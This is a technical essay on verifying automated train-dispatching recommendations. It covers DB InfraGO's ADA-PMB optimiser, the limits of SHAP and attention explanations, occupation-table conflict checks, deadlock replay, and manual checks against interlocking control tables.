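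At the two easiest levels, a heuristic that plans trains one after another in order of priority did best. The comparison at higher levels also somewhat favours the new method. All trains ran at the same speed, which packed about 64 of the 80 onto the network at once, compared with 46 when speeds varied. The researchers acknowledge that two of the rival methods were designed for varied speeds and did much worse when all speeds were the same. The researchers' main aim was to get as many trains as possible to their destinations, with delay secondary, so the results offer little help in deciding which of two trains a signaller should send first.

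The larger difficulty for justification is that the policies never produce an explicit plan. They choose each train's next move separately at every step, using a forecast of where the other trains will go. That forecast can be wrong because the other trains' moves are also chosen separately. ARS has the same weakness.

A railway could avoid this by running the policies forward in a simulator and recording when each train uses each section. A checker could then test the recorded plan and reject it if it ended in deadlock. The railway cannot work out from an average of up to four stuck trains how many of the 50 runs it would have to reject. The plan would also be valid only while trains kept to it. If the policies remained in control after the signaller accepted the plan, they could respond to the next small delay with actions the signaller had never seen.

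A plan recorded in this way still has no lower bound, so the signaller cannot tell how much better another plan might be. Naldini and colleagues say learned schedulers appeal less to railways because their plans are not guaranteed to be feasible and the models are opaque. A checker can largely solve the first problem by testing each plan. Opacity then matters less for feasibility, but the test does not provide a lower bound.

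### How ADA-PMB reaches a recommendation

Few railways use automatic rescheduling. Knutsen and colleagues know of two large American freight railways and parts of the Swiss network that do. Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB is an unusually useful case because it already advises dispatchers and some signallers, and its developers have published why they chose one method over another.

Zieger and Richta, who work for DB InfraGO, considered machine learning but rejected it as the core of the system. A learned model may find good solutions, but it is hard to explain why it found them or to prove that they are the best. DB InfraGO must also treat all train operators equally, including those that compete with Deutsche Bahn's own trains. An optimiser works from a written objective and reports how far its plan might be from the best one, which helps the company show it has followed the rules.

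The argument about proof is the strongest of these. Opacity alone would not rule out a learned scheduler, because a separate checker could still test its plans. But the railway would also need a proof of each plan's quality, and if it runs an exact solver to get one, it may as well use the solver's plan.

Showing that a scheduler treats operators equally takes more evidence than a written objective. ADA-PMB weights delays by train priority, so the weights chosen can favour operators that run certain kinds of train. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025), Richta told a conference that Germany's rail regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, rigorously checks for bias towards Deutsche Bahn's trains.

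ADA-PMB takes a snapshot of the area from data in the operations centres. The data describe the track in detail, including every signal and stopping place, along with any closures, the timetable, the latest train positions and the routes that the interlocking has already set. The program lists the possible paths for each train and notes which routes exclude one another.

It then works out speed profiles, the different ways a train could speed up and slow down along a route. A train must be able to stop at every main signal and start again from there. In Zieger and Richta's example, these requirements alone produce ten profiles for a single stretch between two signals. Without them, the optimiser might schedule a train to pass a signal at full speed when it would actually be pulling away from a stop, and every later time in the plan would be too early.

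The optimiser chooses a path, a speed profile and a place in the order for each train. It aims to minimise total delay at passenger and freight customers' stops, weighted by train priority. Gurobi, the commercial solver, has 60 seconds to find a plan, and Richta gives a target of 30 seconds for urban railways. A plan covering the next 20 minutes is often enough, since too much changes over longer periods. Single-track lines may need a longer plan, because trains can pass each other only at certain stations.

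ADA-PMB uses a result only if the solver has proved that it lies within 10% of the best possible. Otherwise the dispatcher gets no new recommendation from that run. This filter is sensible, but it can still accept a plan that isn't the best. Gurobi calculates the gap as a share of the delay in the plan it has found. Sending 2B first causes ten minutes of delay and the best plan causes nine, so the gap is exactly 10% and the worse order would pass.

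A solver would finish a two-train problem almost at once and find the better order. In a large area, the wrong order could remain at one junction among many. If a plan has 200 minutes of total delay and a 10% optimality gap, up to 20 of those minutes might be avoidable, but the gap does not show where they are. The gap describes the whole plan, while the dispatcher receives separate recommendations about particular trains, so a 10% gap does not establish that putting 1A first is right.

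The gap also depends on the solver's own lower bound. Gurobi incorrectly reported optimality in Ihalainen and colleagues' tests, which is a reason to check that bound independently.

Trains keep moving while the solver works. After each run, ADA-PMB compares the result with the current state of the track and tries to follow the planned speeds and times as closely as that state allows. The dispatcher's recommendations come from this adjusted plan, so a checker should test it too. The 10% limit applies to the snapshot, and the later adjustment could push the plan past that limit.

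The same caution applies where two planning areas meet. Larger areas take more computation, so DB InfraGO divides the network and runs a separate copy of ADA-PMB for each part. In Zieger and Richta's example, one area lets a fast train overtake a slow one. Unless the copy for the next area receives this change, it plans for the old order and makes an oncoming train wait too long. The proposed solution is to pass the trains' expected entry times from each area to the next. Zieger and Richta accept that this does not always produce the best plan for the whole network, and that neighbouring plans may take several runs to settle.

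### Learned hints inside an exact solver

ADA-PMB uses machine learning only to speed up the search. Commercial solvers accept hints, which are suggested values for some of the variables. Good hints help the solver reach a good plan sooner.

Most hints come from the previous run, because traffic does not change completely in a minute. For trains whose previous solution is no longer usable, a model trained on past situations and their solutions predicts a speed profile. Richta reports that this improves performance by up to about 10%. DB InfraGO also trained a model to predict whether two trains should swap places, but does not use it because it brought no significant gain.

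The solver can depart from a hint, and every plan must still satisfy all the constraints. Suppose the model produces the wrong hint, to send 2B first. The solver begins with a plan that causes ten minutes of delay. Its lower bound is still five minutes, so it has to examine the other branch, where it finds the plan that causes nine. The bad hint adds one step to the search.

In a large area, bad hints could use up so much of the 60 seconds that the gap stays above 10%, and the dispatcher would then get no recommendation. This is a real drawback in a disruption, when conditions differ most from the training data. But a wrong prediction cannot put two trains in the same section at once in the finished plan or make the solver's lower bound false.

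This protection covers only hints, not other ways to speed up a solver. ADA-PMB also uses heuristics to calculate lower limits, such as the shortest time a train could take between two points. If a program treats such a limit as a constraint and sets it too high, the solver will exclude feasible plans, and its proof will cover only the plans that remain. Unlike hints, these limits therefore need to be checked by engineers as carefully as the track data.

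### The pilots and their status in 2026

Zieger and Richta list six active areas without naming them. The traffic figures match six pilots in Richta's later slides.

| Area | Start of pilot | Trains a day | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin S-Bahn | 2020, extended in May 2024 | 1,800 | Urban |
| Frankfurt to Hanau | November 2022 | 500 | Mixed |
| Stuttgart to Plochingen | April 2023 | 950 | Mixed |
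| Frankfurt to Riedstadt-Goddelau | July 2023 | 2,200 | Mixed |
| Munich S-Bahn, central section | October 2023 | 900 | Urban |
| Munich S-Bahn, two outer branches | February 2024 | 500 | Mixed |

Berlin was a fairly simple place to begin because all the trains there run at similar speeds. The order of trains matters more in mixed traffic, where a slow freight train can hold up an express for many kilometres. DB InfraGO has since added pilots between Löhne and Bad Bentheim, between Munich and Lindau, and on the Kinzig valley line east of Frankfurt. The Berlin pilot had ended by September 2025.

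Richta estimates that when staff followed the merging recommendations around Frankfurt, trains gained an average of 100 seconds relative to their timetable. The effect varied widely between locations and was weak at Frankfurt's main station. Staff chose which recommendations to follow and may have chosen those that were most obviously right, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of the advice.

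Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German group set up to make the railway more reliable, puts the same gain at up to 100 seconds. In its final report, from March 2026, the taskforce says that nobody in Germany yet uses AI in dispatching outside pilots. It calls for at least ten pilot lines during 2026 and a gradual national introduction from early 2027, which the Bundesnetzagentur is to monitor. It also expects DB InfraGO to connect the assistant to the main dispatching system by early 2027. In November 2025, Railway Gazette International had reported a target of December 2026 for that connection.

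Another reason to want better justifications, according to the task force, is that train operators already find some human dispatchers' decisions opaque, which has caused mistrust. The task force wants operators to learn both the rules for decisions and the resulting decisions. Days later, an operator whose train has lost its place can examine a written objective and a timed plan more easily than a dispatcher's memory of a busy shift.

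### What SHAP values describe

Some railways may still want a learned scheduler, perhaps because it responds in a fraction of a second. Several methods describe how such a model reaches its output. The best known for individual decisions is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the inputs.

Suppose a model returns a score between 0 and 1 for sending 1A first, and uses only 1A's class and its lateness. With typical values for both inputs, the score is 0.50. Giving the model 1A's actual class raises the score to 0.60, giving it only the actual lateness raises it to 0.70, and giving it both raises it to 0.90. The contribution of each input depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

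Class: ½ × [(0.60 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.70)] = 0.15

Lateness: ½ × [(0.70 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.60)] = 0.25

The two contributions add up to 0.40, exactly the difference between the typical and actual scores. With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could be added. Twenty inputs form more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the values.

A signaller could read from this that lateness affected the model's score more than class did. Now suppose a track worker has just phoned to say that platform 2 is closed. The model's inputs have not changed, so its score and both SHAP values stay the same. The plan works if platform 2 is open and fails if it is closed, but the explanation is the same in both cases, so it cannot be evidence that the plan works.

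Adding the state of platform 2 to the inputs would not solve the problem. The closure might lower the score by 0.20 to 0.70, which would still favour sending 1A to a closed platform. An interlocking condition has to hold completely, while an attribution only measures how far an input moved a score.

### Attention weights and decision-tree copies

Attention is a step in many neural networks that combines information from several sources, giving each a weight. The weights add up to 1, so they are easy to chart. Castagna and colleagues use attention in the policy that routes moving trains. The policy receives descriptions of the train and of two others it might conflict with, and combines them using 16 separate sets of weights.

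If such a policy stopped 2B and put a weight of 0.7 on 1A, a signaller might take this to mean that 2B was waiting for 1A. The weight only describes how much of 1A's data entered one step of the calculation. This network then combines the result with the original data and passes both through three more layers, which can amplify or cancel what came from 1A. Even a signaller who read the weight correctly would not know from it whether stopping 2B avoids a conflict, but could learn this directly from the times at which both trains use the junction.

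A surrogate decision tree is a simpler model that imitates the original. Engineers record many situations and the policy's action in each, then fit a tree of yes-or-no questions that predicts the actions. One branch might be "if the train is an express and less than ten minutes late, send it first." People can follow such a tree without knowing about neural networks.

The tree's quality depends on how often it agrees with the policy. If they agree on 95% of decisions and disagreements are independent, the tree matches the policy throughout a 20-decision plan only about 36% of the time. Disagreements are also likely to cluster in unusual situations, such as major disruptions, because these are rare in the recorded data.

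If the decision tree disagrees with the policy it describes, it gives a reason for a decision the policy did not take. Even when they agree, the signaller has a rule of thumb that can be wrong in a particular case. "Expresses less than ten minutes late go first" may describe the policy perfectly and still cause 15 minutes of delay when the other order would cause ten.

### Where descriptions of a model help

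These methods are more useful to engineers than to signallers, because engineers need to understand how a model behaves across thousands of decisions. Castagna and colleagues, for example, counted the actions of an earlier policy and found that fewer than 15% of its "forward" commands started a train's journey. The policy was getting little training on one of its most important decisions, so they created a separate policy for departures.

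SHAP values could similarly help engineers check whether the model meets the duty to treat operators equally. If the operator's name regularly changes the scores, engineers have found a fault worth investigating. SHAP values cannot rule out unequal treatment, though, because even when the name has no regular effect, the model may favour one operator through a feature that stands in for the name, such as a type of train that only one company runs.

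A decision tree that copies a policy is much more useful if the railway runs the tree instead of the policy. The reasons the tree gives for a plan are then always the real ones, and engineers can test every branch. The tree may perform worse than the policy, and its plans still need a checker.

During a shift, a signaller can use an attribution at most to choose which input to confirm. If 1A's forecast contributed most to a recommendation, the signaller might telephone the driver before acting. With an exact solver, the signaller can ask the driver a more precise question. Rerunning the solver with later arrival times for 1A would show that 2B should go first if 1A arrives more than 30 seconds later than forecast, so the signaller could ask whether a delay that long is likely.

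## Showing that the plan runs without conflict or deadlock

The interlocking reserves track for a train before it arrives and keeps it reserved until the whole train has gone, so a list of arrival times is not enough to rule out a conflict. An occupation table lists which train has reserved each track section, and when each reservation starts and ends. If two trains' reservations for the same section overlap, the plan contains a conflict.

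### Building the occupation table

A program can build the table by following each train along its proposed path and calculating when it needs each section. Engineers call the time a train holds a section the blocking time. Lenze and Nießen divide it into six parts in *Optimization of Speed Changes and Its Effects on Running Time and Capacity*. The durations below are invented, for a 200-metre train running at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) through a 1,000-metre section. The previous signal is another 1,000 metres back.

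| Part | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Route setting | The interlocking moves and locks the points and clears the signal | 10 |
| Signal watching | The driver sees the signal and reacts | 10 |
| Approach | The train runs from the previous signal to the section | 50 |
| Running | The front of the train crosses the section | 50 |
| Clearing | The rest of the train leaves the section | 10 |
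| Release | The interlocking unlocks the section | 5 |

The train blocks the section for 135 seconds but is physically in it for only 60. The blocking time includes the approach because the driver would have to start slowing down at the previous signal if the section were not yet free. A train already waiting at the section's own signal needs no approach time.

On a graph of time against distance, a train's holds form steps, which engineers call a blocking-time stairway. Two trains can follow each other closely as long as their stairways don't overlap. *Precomputing Multi-Agent Path Replanning Using Temporal Flexibility* (2026) uses the railway terms "critical block" for the section where one train directly follows the other and "buffer time" for any gap between their holds.

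Holds are longer if the interlocking releases a whole route at once. *Solving the train-platforming problem via a two-level Lagrangian Relaxation approach* (2024) describes an interlocking that locks all the points in a route together and frees them together after the train has cleared it. Other interlockings free each part of the route behind the train, as with points P1 in James and Roggenbach's small station. The invented station works the first way, since each train holds the junction and platform 2 as one piece.

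Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues (2025) point out in *DISPLIB*, a public library of train dispatching problems, that a train longer than one section has to hold the section its front is in and the one behind, because it occupies both.

Pachl warns in *Application of Blocking Time Analysis for Specific Signal Arrangements* that people sometimes misapply blocking time analysis to particular signal arrangements. He shows how to calculate approach times and handle overlaps, the stretches of track beyond a signal that must also be clear. A signaller could not find such a mistake during a disruption, so engineers need to settle these calculations for every signal when they install the checker.

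### Finding an overlap

Once the table exists, the check is short:

1. Group the holds by track section.
2. Within each section, sort the holds by start time.
3. Subtract the end of each hold from the start of the next one.

A positive result is slack. Zero means the second train takes over the track the moment the first releases it, and a negative result is a conflict.

Comparing each hold with the next, in order of start time, is enough to establish whether a section has a conflict. If the first hold overlaps the third, it also overlaps the second, which starts no later than the third, so the conflict shows up when the times of the first two are subtracted. To list every conflict, the program also has to store the latest end time so far.

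The proposal to send 1A first gives this table:

| Track | Train | From | Until | Slack before the next train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | Failed train | Before 10:00 | Unknown | No other train may enter |
| Junction and platform 2 | 1A | 10:02 | 10:05 | 0 minutes |
| Junction and platform 2 | 2B | 10:05 | 10:11 | No later train in the plan |

2B's start minus 1A's end is 10:05 − 10:05, or zero, so the plan passes. If a faulty scheduler had 2B enter at 10:04 and leave at 10:10, the result would be 10:04 − 10:05, or minus one minute, because both trains would hold the junction and platform 2 from 10:04 to 10:05.

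The faulty plan appears to cause less delay than the correct one. It has 1A clearing five minutes late and 2B three minutes late, a total of eight minutes instead of nine. A signaller who compared only the totals would choose it, but the interlocking would refuse 2B's route at 10:04. 2B would then stand at the signal for at least a minute while the rest of its plan went out of date.

The correct plan passes with no slack, so it works only if the three minutes for 1A and the six for 2B include every part of the blocking time. If the scheduler had left out 30 seconds for setting 2B's route, 2B's hold would begin at 10:04:30 and the plan would fail. Lenze and Nießen cite guidance from the International Union of Railways that suggests occupying a mixed-traffic line for 60% of the time, whereas the two trains occupy the junction for 100% of the time from 10:02 to 10:11. That guidance is for assessing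 the capacity of a line, not for recovering from a breakdown, but it indicates how unusual it is to run with no slack.

The subtraction tests only the holds in the table, so a scheduler could pass by leaving out a section or reporting too short a hold. The checker should therefore calculate the holds itself from the proposed paths, then confirm that each path is continuous and that no train is scheduled to run faster than it can. Kloster and colleagues include both requirements in their definition of a feasible plan, and they publish a program that verifies solutions.

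Sorting takes the most computation, roughly *n* log *n* comparisons for *n* holds, followed by fewer than *n* subtractions. The largest problem in DISPLIB has 52,741 possible train operations. Even if a plan used all of them, with one hold each, sorting would take fewer than a million comparisons, which a computer can do in well under a second. For ten trains through one junction, a person with a sorted list needs to do nine subtractions.

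Finding a plan is much harder. The problem is NP-hard even if any feasible plan will do, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In a competition on the DISPLIB problems, only a few teams produced feasible plans for all of them within the limit of ten minutes of computing time per problem.

### When no holds overlap but no train can move

In the deadlock variant of the example, the branch is single track and 2B is waiting on it, while a third train, 2C, is in platform 2 and must leave by the branch. The failed train still occupies platform 1. The interlocking rejects the routes for 2B and 2C, so they are safe but cannot move.

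A faulty plan could have the two trains change places at 10:05:

| Track | Until 10:05 | From 10:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Junction and platform 2 | 2C | 2B |
| Branch | 2B | 2C |

Neither row contains an overlap, so the plan passes the subtraction test, even though the trains would have to go through each other. Kloster and colleagues call this swapping. It arises when a model lets a train release track the instant it moves on. With real clearing times, 2C would hold platform 2 until its last carriage had left, and the table would show an overlap. But some railway models round times to the minute, so one train's arrival from a single line and another's departure along it can both be timed at 12:00. Kloster and colleagues keep such models usable by requiring a plan to put all its movements in one order. No order works for 2B and 2C, because each would have to move before the other.

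A checker can test the order by replaying it:

1. Record which sections each train holds at the start.
2. Take the next movement and confirm that the sections ahead are free.
3. Give those sections to the train, and free the ones behind it once the train fits entirely in the sections ahead.
4. Repeat until every train has reached its destination, or reject the plan at the first movement that fails.

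If the replay finishes, the trains are not in a deadlock or heading for one, because the plan gives them a way to proceed without one. In the terminology of certifying algorithms, the plan is the certificate. *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction* (Luteberget, 2021) defines the absence of deadlock as the existence of a correct plan.

The replay uses no times. Luteberget notes that speed and braking don't affect deadlock, because a valid order stays valid however long each movement takes. If 1A runs late, it can therefore disrupt the occupation table, but it won't create a deadlock as long as the signaller keeps to the planned order.

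Train length matters. One of Luteberget's examples has four stations, each with two tracks, joined by single lines. Two trains, each too long for any station track, approach each other. They can still move, but every possible sequence of moves ends with them face to face. He calls this state "bound for deadlock". 2B and 2C were in it as soon as 2B entered the single track, if there was no passing place between 2B and the station. The check should run before the signaller lets 2B onto the branch, because after that somebody has to push or pull a train backwards.

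### Proving that a deadlock is unavoidable

If a scheduler finds no plan, the signaller needs to know whether it ran out of time or no plan exists. Proving that no plan exists is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible sequence of moves.

*Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets* (Oriolo and Russo Russo, 2024) explains how the difficulty of deciding whether trains can avoid deadlock depends on the space they have to wait. If every location has room for at least two trains, a program can decide quickly, and the traffic can always get through unless some trains are already blocking one another. If every location holds only one train, the problem is NP-hard, even on simple networks such as grids. Railways have many such single-train locations; in 2015, only about 11% of the American network was double track.

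Oriolo and Russo Russo extend the easy case to networks where some locations have room for only one train and others have room for more. They prove that the traffic can get through if no train is standing at a single-train location and the trains at the larger locations do not form a certain blocking pattern, which a program can check for quickly. This condition fits the advice to let trains pass through single track but not wait on it. Train 2B is already waiting on single track, so the condition cannot be used to determine whether the traffic can get through in that case.

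Luteberget's program handles such cases by exact search. It translates the tracks, trains and rules into true-or-false conditions and gives them to a solver, which looks for a plan one step at a time. Each step can contain moves by several trains. The program requires every train to take a route as soon as it becomes free, so the solver does not search through plans that differ only in when a train sits idle. If no sequence of the current length satisfies the conditions, the trains are bound for deadlock.

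The program took 0.28 seconds to prove that two trains could not pass each other on a line with 100 stations. Without the rule about moving early, it could not finish within a minute for 20 stations. The program took at most 0.19 seconds on each of 20 test cases from earlier research, which had up to seven trains. The earlier method took more than a minute on seven of them, though it ran on a different computer and also suggested places to park trains during recovery. These cases are small, but a disruption at one station is often small too. A quick proof that no plan exists gives staff more time to arrange a reversing move.

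### What happens after the plan ends

A replay rules out deadlock only if it runs every train to its destination. Most schedulers stop planning before that point. ADA-PMB often plans 20 minutes ahead, and Zieger and Richta describe its plans as free of follow-on conflicts within the area it monitors. If a plan ended at minute 20 with 2C in platform 2 and 2B on the branch, it would contain no conflict but would leave both trains stuck.

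Vujanic and Hill (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Dynamic Traffic Optimization Of Railway Systems*, give an example with three trains. Two of them come from separate branches and join a single line with two passing places, while the third approaches from the other end. The scheduler looks only two or three stopping points ahead for each train. Its plan is feasible over that distance, and the trains run exactly to time, but following it leads them into deadlock.

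They remedy this by requiring every plan to end in a safe state, with each train at a stopping point and at least one free track at every stopping point. From there, the trains can always continue, if necessary one at a time. This holds for any feasible plan, so the scheduler can stop at the first one it finds. When the scheduler replans, the new plan must take each train at least as far as the point already committed to, or the guarantee fails. The proof also assumes unlimited room at the trains' final destinations.

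The invented station cannot meet this condition while a train stands in platform 2, because the failed train occupies the only other platform. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the plan could still work if, for example, 2B can leave along a free line. A busy station will often fail to meet the condition during a disruption. When that happens, the justification should list where each train stands when the plan ends and which track it will use to leave, and the checker should continue the replay until those trains reach a place with room to pass.

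### Checking a plan by eye

A program can check the occupation table more easily than a person can. For people, research on robots offers a visual check. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *MAPS-X*, divide a plan into time segments in which no two robots' paths touch, and draw one picture for each segment. If the lines in every picture stay apart, the robots cannot collide. This test is stricter than it needs to be to prevent collisions, because two robots that cross the same point at different times must do so in separate pictures, but it lets the viewer ignore timing within each picture.

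The cutting algorithm extends the first segment until two paths touch, cuts just before that moment, and starts the next segment there. Each segment is as long as possible, so no other way of cutting the same plan needs fewer pictures. The number of checks grows at most with the square of the plan's length.

Finding a plan that needs few pictures is harder. On a network that may contain one-way links, it is NP-complete even for two robots, whereas ordinary path planning for a fixed number of robots takes polynomial time. MAPS-X works with planners that grow a tree of possible movements. It counts the pictures along each branch and rejects any movement that would push the count over a limit. A "lazy" version counts the pictures only after it has a complete plan. With two robots in an open space and a limit of one picture, MAPS-X succeeded within 30 seconds in 90.5% of 200 runs and the lazy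 version in 7.2%. For three robots in a hallway, reducing the limit to one picture raised the average time from about 4 seconds to 29.

The same researchers later adapted conflict-based search, a standard method, to handle larger groups (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022, *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*). Conflict-based search first plans each robot's path separately. When two robots collide, it tries two new plans, each barring a different one of them from that place at that time. The adapted version also does this when paths cross without a collision and the plan needs too many pictures.

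They tried several ways of replanning a single path. A search that prioritised using few pictures nearly always ran out of time on a 33-by-33 grid. The most successful method treated every place another robot used during a segment as an obstacle for that whole segment. With 30 robots on that grid, it reduced the pictures from about 24 to 6 in similar computing time, but the robots' paths became longer. The method can also miss solutions.

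Neither paper tested whether people catch faulty plans this way. The researchers rely mainly on evidence that the brain detects crossing lines early in visual processing.

For the invented station, the method gives two pictures. The first covers 10:02 to 10:05 and shows 1A running through the junction and platform 2 while 2B waits on the branch. The second shows 2B using the same track after 1A has gone. The faulty plan has no such pair because both trains hold the junction between 10:04 and 10:05, so any picture covering that minute shows two trains on the same track.

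The grid version needs a correction before a railway could use it. Each picture ends one step before the next begins, so neither shows the move between them. If 2B and 2C swapped places during that move, the first picture would end with 2C in the platform and 2B on the branch, the second would begin with them the other way round, and neither would show their paths crossing. The planner forbids swaps, but a person checking its work should not have to rely on that.

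Drawing trains at their full length solves this. Each picture should mark every section a train holds, including those its rear has yet to clear, so 2C would cover both the platform and the branch as it left. Kottinger and colleagues say their definitions extend to robots with a two-dimensional shape. The grid model removes a robot at its destination, but trains stay where they stop, so every picture has to show the failed train in platform 1.

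Trains that follow one another are a bigger difficulty. The method needs a new picture each time the second train enters a section that the first has used since the last cut. If the second train stays two sections behind over a run of 20 sections, the method needs about ten pictures for a straightforward movement. In one of the MAPS-X examples, a robot waits for another to get well ahead in a corridor, which saves a picture but makes the plan longer. A railway should not delay passengers to reduce the number of pictures. It could instead cut up the plan it already has, using the pictures for junctions and single track, and blocking-time stairways for trains that follow each other.

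The pictures also don't show how much slack separates the trains, so each picture needs a condition as well as a time. If 1A leaves 40 seconds late, a picture labelled "from 10:05" is wrong until it leaves, but the label "after 1A has cleared platform 2" is still correct.

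## Checking a proposal by hand against the interlocking rules

An occupation table can show that the track will be free when 2B arrives, but the interlocking also tests the other conditions in the control table before it clears a signal. A person can compare each step of a proposal with the control table to work out which step, if any, the interlocking will refuse.

### Reading a row

Each row describes one route and each column one kind of condition. These are the main columns:

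| Column | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Points | The position, normal or reverse, in which each set must lie and lock |
| Sections clear | The track sections that must contain no train |
| Routes excluded | The other routes that must not be set |
| Overlap | The track beyond the next signal that must be clear in case the train runs past it |
| Flank protection | The points, derailers or stop signals that keep vehicles from running in from the side |
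| Approach locking | How long the locks stay on if the signaller takes the route back in front of a train |
| Release | The sections the train must pass before the points and track become free |

railML's *Control Table*, a tutorial page for a railway data format, groups the equipment in a row by whether it lies on the approach, on the route or off the route. The equipment off the route is easy to overlook because the train never touches it.

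The table must explicitly prevent two conflicting routes from being set together when the position of the points does not already do so, for example when two trains approach one platform from opposite ends. Pachl's table for a small junction, where a single line leaves a double line, covers 12 routes. Of the 66 possible pairs, 58 cannot be set together.

Exclusion works in both directions, so a quick test of the table is to check that each excluded pair appears in two rows. One pair in Pachl's table fails this test. The row for route 11-B1 excludes 12-A1, but the row for 12-A1 excludes "11-A1", a route that the junction does not have. This is almost certainly a misprint and is harmless in a textbook, but the same error in a working table could be dangerous. Both routes need the same four sets of points in the normal position, so the points would not keep the trains apart.

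The overlap can make the order of requests matter. Some railways do not require an overlap if the signal at the far end of the route is already clear, so a signaller there may have to set a train's route out of a platform before setting its route in. On other railways the overlap can "swing" from one track to another while the route stays set, so one row may offer two ways to meet the condition.

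Flank protection can also depend on the order in which routes are set. Two routes may need the same set of points for protection, but in opposite positions. Pachl describes interlockings that always give the points to the same route, others that give them to the route with higher priority, and others that give them to whichever route was set first. Equipment further away must then protect the other route.

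Approach locking matters if the proposal cancels a route that is already set. On many railways, such a route releases at once if no train is near. Railways that follow German principles lock the route fully as soon as the signal clears, whether or not a train is approaching.

Some interlockings, called geographical interlockings, have no control table. Engineers connect software elements representing the points and signals in the same pattern as the track. When the signaller requests a route, a search spreads from the route's entrance, splits at each set of points and keeps the branch that reaches the exit. To check a proposal by hand, the signaller would need a table that engineers had derived from the layout in advance.

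### The procedure

1. Write down the present state: the occupied sections, the routes already set, the position of the points, and any equipment that somebody has blocked by hand.
2. List the routes the proposal needs, in the order the trains will use them, including the routes out of the station.
3. Find the row for the first route and compare each entry with the state.
4. If every entry holds, change the state to what it will be once the route is set, and again once the train has moved.
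5. Go on to the next route and compare its row with the new state.
6. If an entry fails, write down which one and what would make it true.

A hurried signaller will be most tempted to skip step 4. At 09:58 the junction and platform 2 are clear, crossover 101 is free to move and no route is set. The signaller could compare the routes for 1A and 2B with that state and find that both pass, although the interlocking can never set both at the same time.

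Step 6 shows whether a failed entry is temporary or lasts for the whole plan. An entry that is false because 1A is in platform 2 will become true when 1A leaves, but one that is false because of the broken-down train in platform 1 will stay false throughout.

### The three rows for 1A and 2B

Three routes in the invented station matter here. For brevity, the table leaves out overlaps, flank protection and the routes out of the station, which the example assumes are available. It also leaves out exclusions between the two main-line routes, because they start at the same signal.

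| Route | Crossover 101 | Sections clear | Route that must not be set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line to platform 1 | Normal | Junction, platform 1 | None |
| Main line to platform 2 | Reverse | Junction, platform 2 | Branch to platform 2 |
| Branch to platform 2 | Normal | Junction, platform 2 | Main line to platform 2 |

The first row fails on one entry because the failed train occupies platform 1. The proposal does not move that train, so 1A cannot use its usual platform.

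The other two rows have to be compared with the state at each stage of the plan.

| Stage | Junction and platform 2 | Crossover 101 | Main line to platform 2 | Branch to platform 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:58, no route set | Clear | Free to move | Passes | Passes |
| 1A's route set, 1A still approaching | Clear | Locked reverse | In use | Fails on 101 and on the excluded route |
| 10:02 to 10:05, 1A passing through | Occupied | Locked reverse | In use | Fails on every entry |
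| 10:05, 1A gone | Clear | Free to move | Passes | Passes |
| 2B's route set | Clear, then occupied | Locked normal | Fails | In use |

The two routes must be set one after the other because they need points 101 in opposite positions and share both sections. Once 1A has left platform 2, the sections show clear, the interlocking releases 1A's route, and points 101 can return to normal. The second route can then be set.

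At a station that frees each part of a route behind the train, 101 would unlock earlier, as soon as 1A had passed over it. A signaller watching only the crossover might then expect the branch route to be available. The route would still be unavailable because 1A would be standing in platform 2.

The time 10:05 does not appear in the row. If a door fault kept 1A in the platform until 10:08, the branch route would fail until then.

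The result also assumes that nothing else sets a route in the meantime. 2B can reach the junction at 10:01, a minute before 1A, and its timetable already sends it to platform 2. If the station has ARS, it might set 2B's route first and block 1A. A signaller who accepts the proposal would need to take 2B out of ARS until 1A has passed.

### What the workstation shows

A signaller's screen mainly shows states, such as which sections are occupied, how the points lie and which routes are set. Pachl's procedure for a rejected route relies on these indications. The operator looks first for a conflicting movement, then for equipment locked by hand, and then for equipment that did not release properly after the last train.

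The requirements are in the control table and the interlocking's data. The track beyond platform 2 may show as clear, but the signaller has to know from the table or from experience that 2B's route needs it as an overlap. The screen may also not make clear how long a timed lock has left to run, or which of two routes is currently using a shared set of flank points. Technicians can also disable a route inside the interlocking, a condition that Iliasov and Taylor list in *Automated formal verification of railway signalling interlockings* (2019).

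Neighbouring interlockings add another hidden condition. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error*, by Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, describes interlockings that set and cancelled routes at a neighbour's request without making their own checks. This was safe as long as the neighbour had already made them. Anyone predicting whether such a route will be accepted has to read the rules on both sides of the boundary.

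### When a program should replay the plan

The rows for the two routes into platform 2 contain eight entries in total. At two seconds an entry, a person could compare them in 16 seconds. Diverting six trains through a station, each with one route in and one route out, requires checking 12 rows. The 12 rows in Pachl's table contain 172 entries for points and excluded routes alone, which would take nearly six minutes at the same speed. The person would also have to update the state after every movement.

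A signaller can shorten the check by looking in the row only for the routes that are set, usually a handful, instead of checking every excluded route. This removes most of the work on exclusions, but the signaller still has to check the points, sections and overlaps.

Real tables are also much longer than Pachl's. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* gives figures for three British interlockings with 64, 140 and 190 routes, and a large station area may have two to four interlockings. The signaller has to find the right rows before comparing anything.

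A program should therefore do the comparison when a proposal has more than two or three routes. It can replay the proposal by requesting each route from a model of the interlocking, moving the train, releasing the track behind it and requesting the next route. This replay tests every column, whereas the deadlock replay in the previous section tests only whether the sections ahead are free. It is also safer than checking by hand for a short plan that involves swinging overlaps, shared flank points or a second interlocking.

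The person then needs only a short list, which for 1A and 2B could read:

- The interlocking should accept 1A's route now, and 2B's route once 1A has left platform 2.
- Confirm that the failed train will stay in platform 1.
- Take 2B out of ARS before setting 1A's route.

If the replay fails, the program should show the route and the entry, for example "2B's route at 10:04 fails because 1A occupies platform 2". The signaller can check that statement against one row without repeating the whole replay.

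### When the model differs from the installed data

A replay predicts what the model of the interlocking would accept, which may differ from what the interlocking itself will accept. Seisenberger and colleagues likewise note that, in verification generally, trust in a system depends largely on trust in the model of it.

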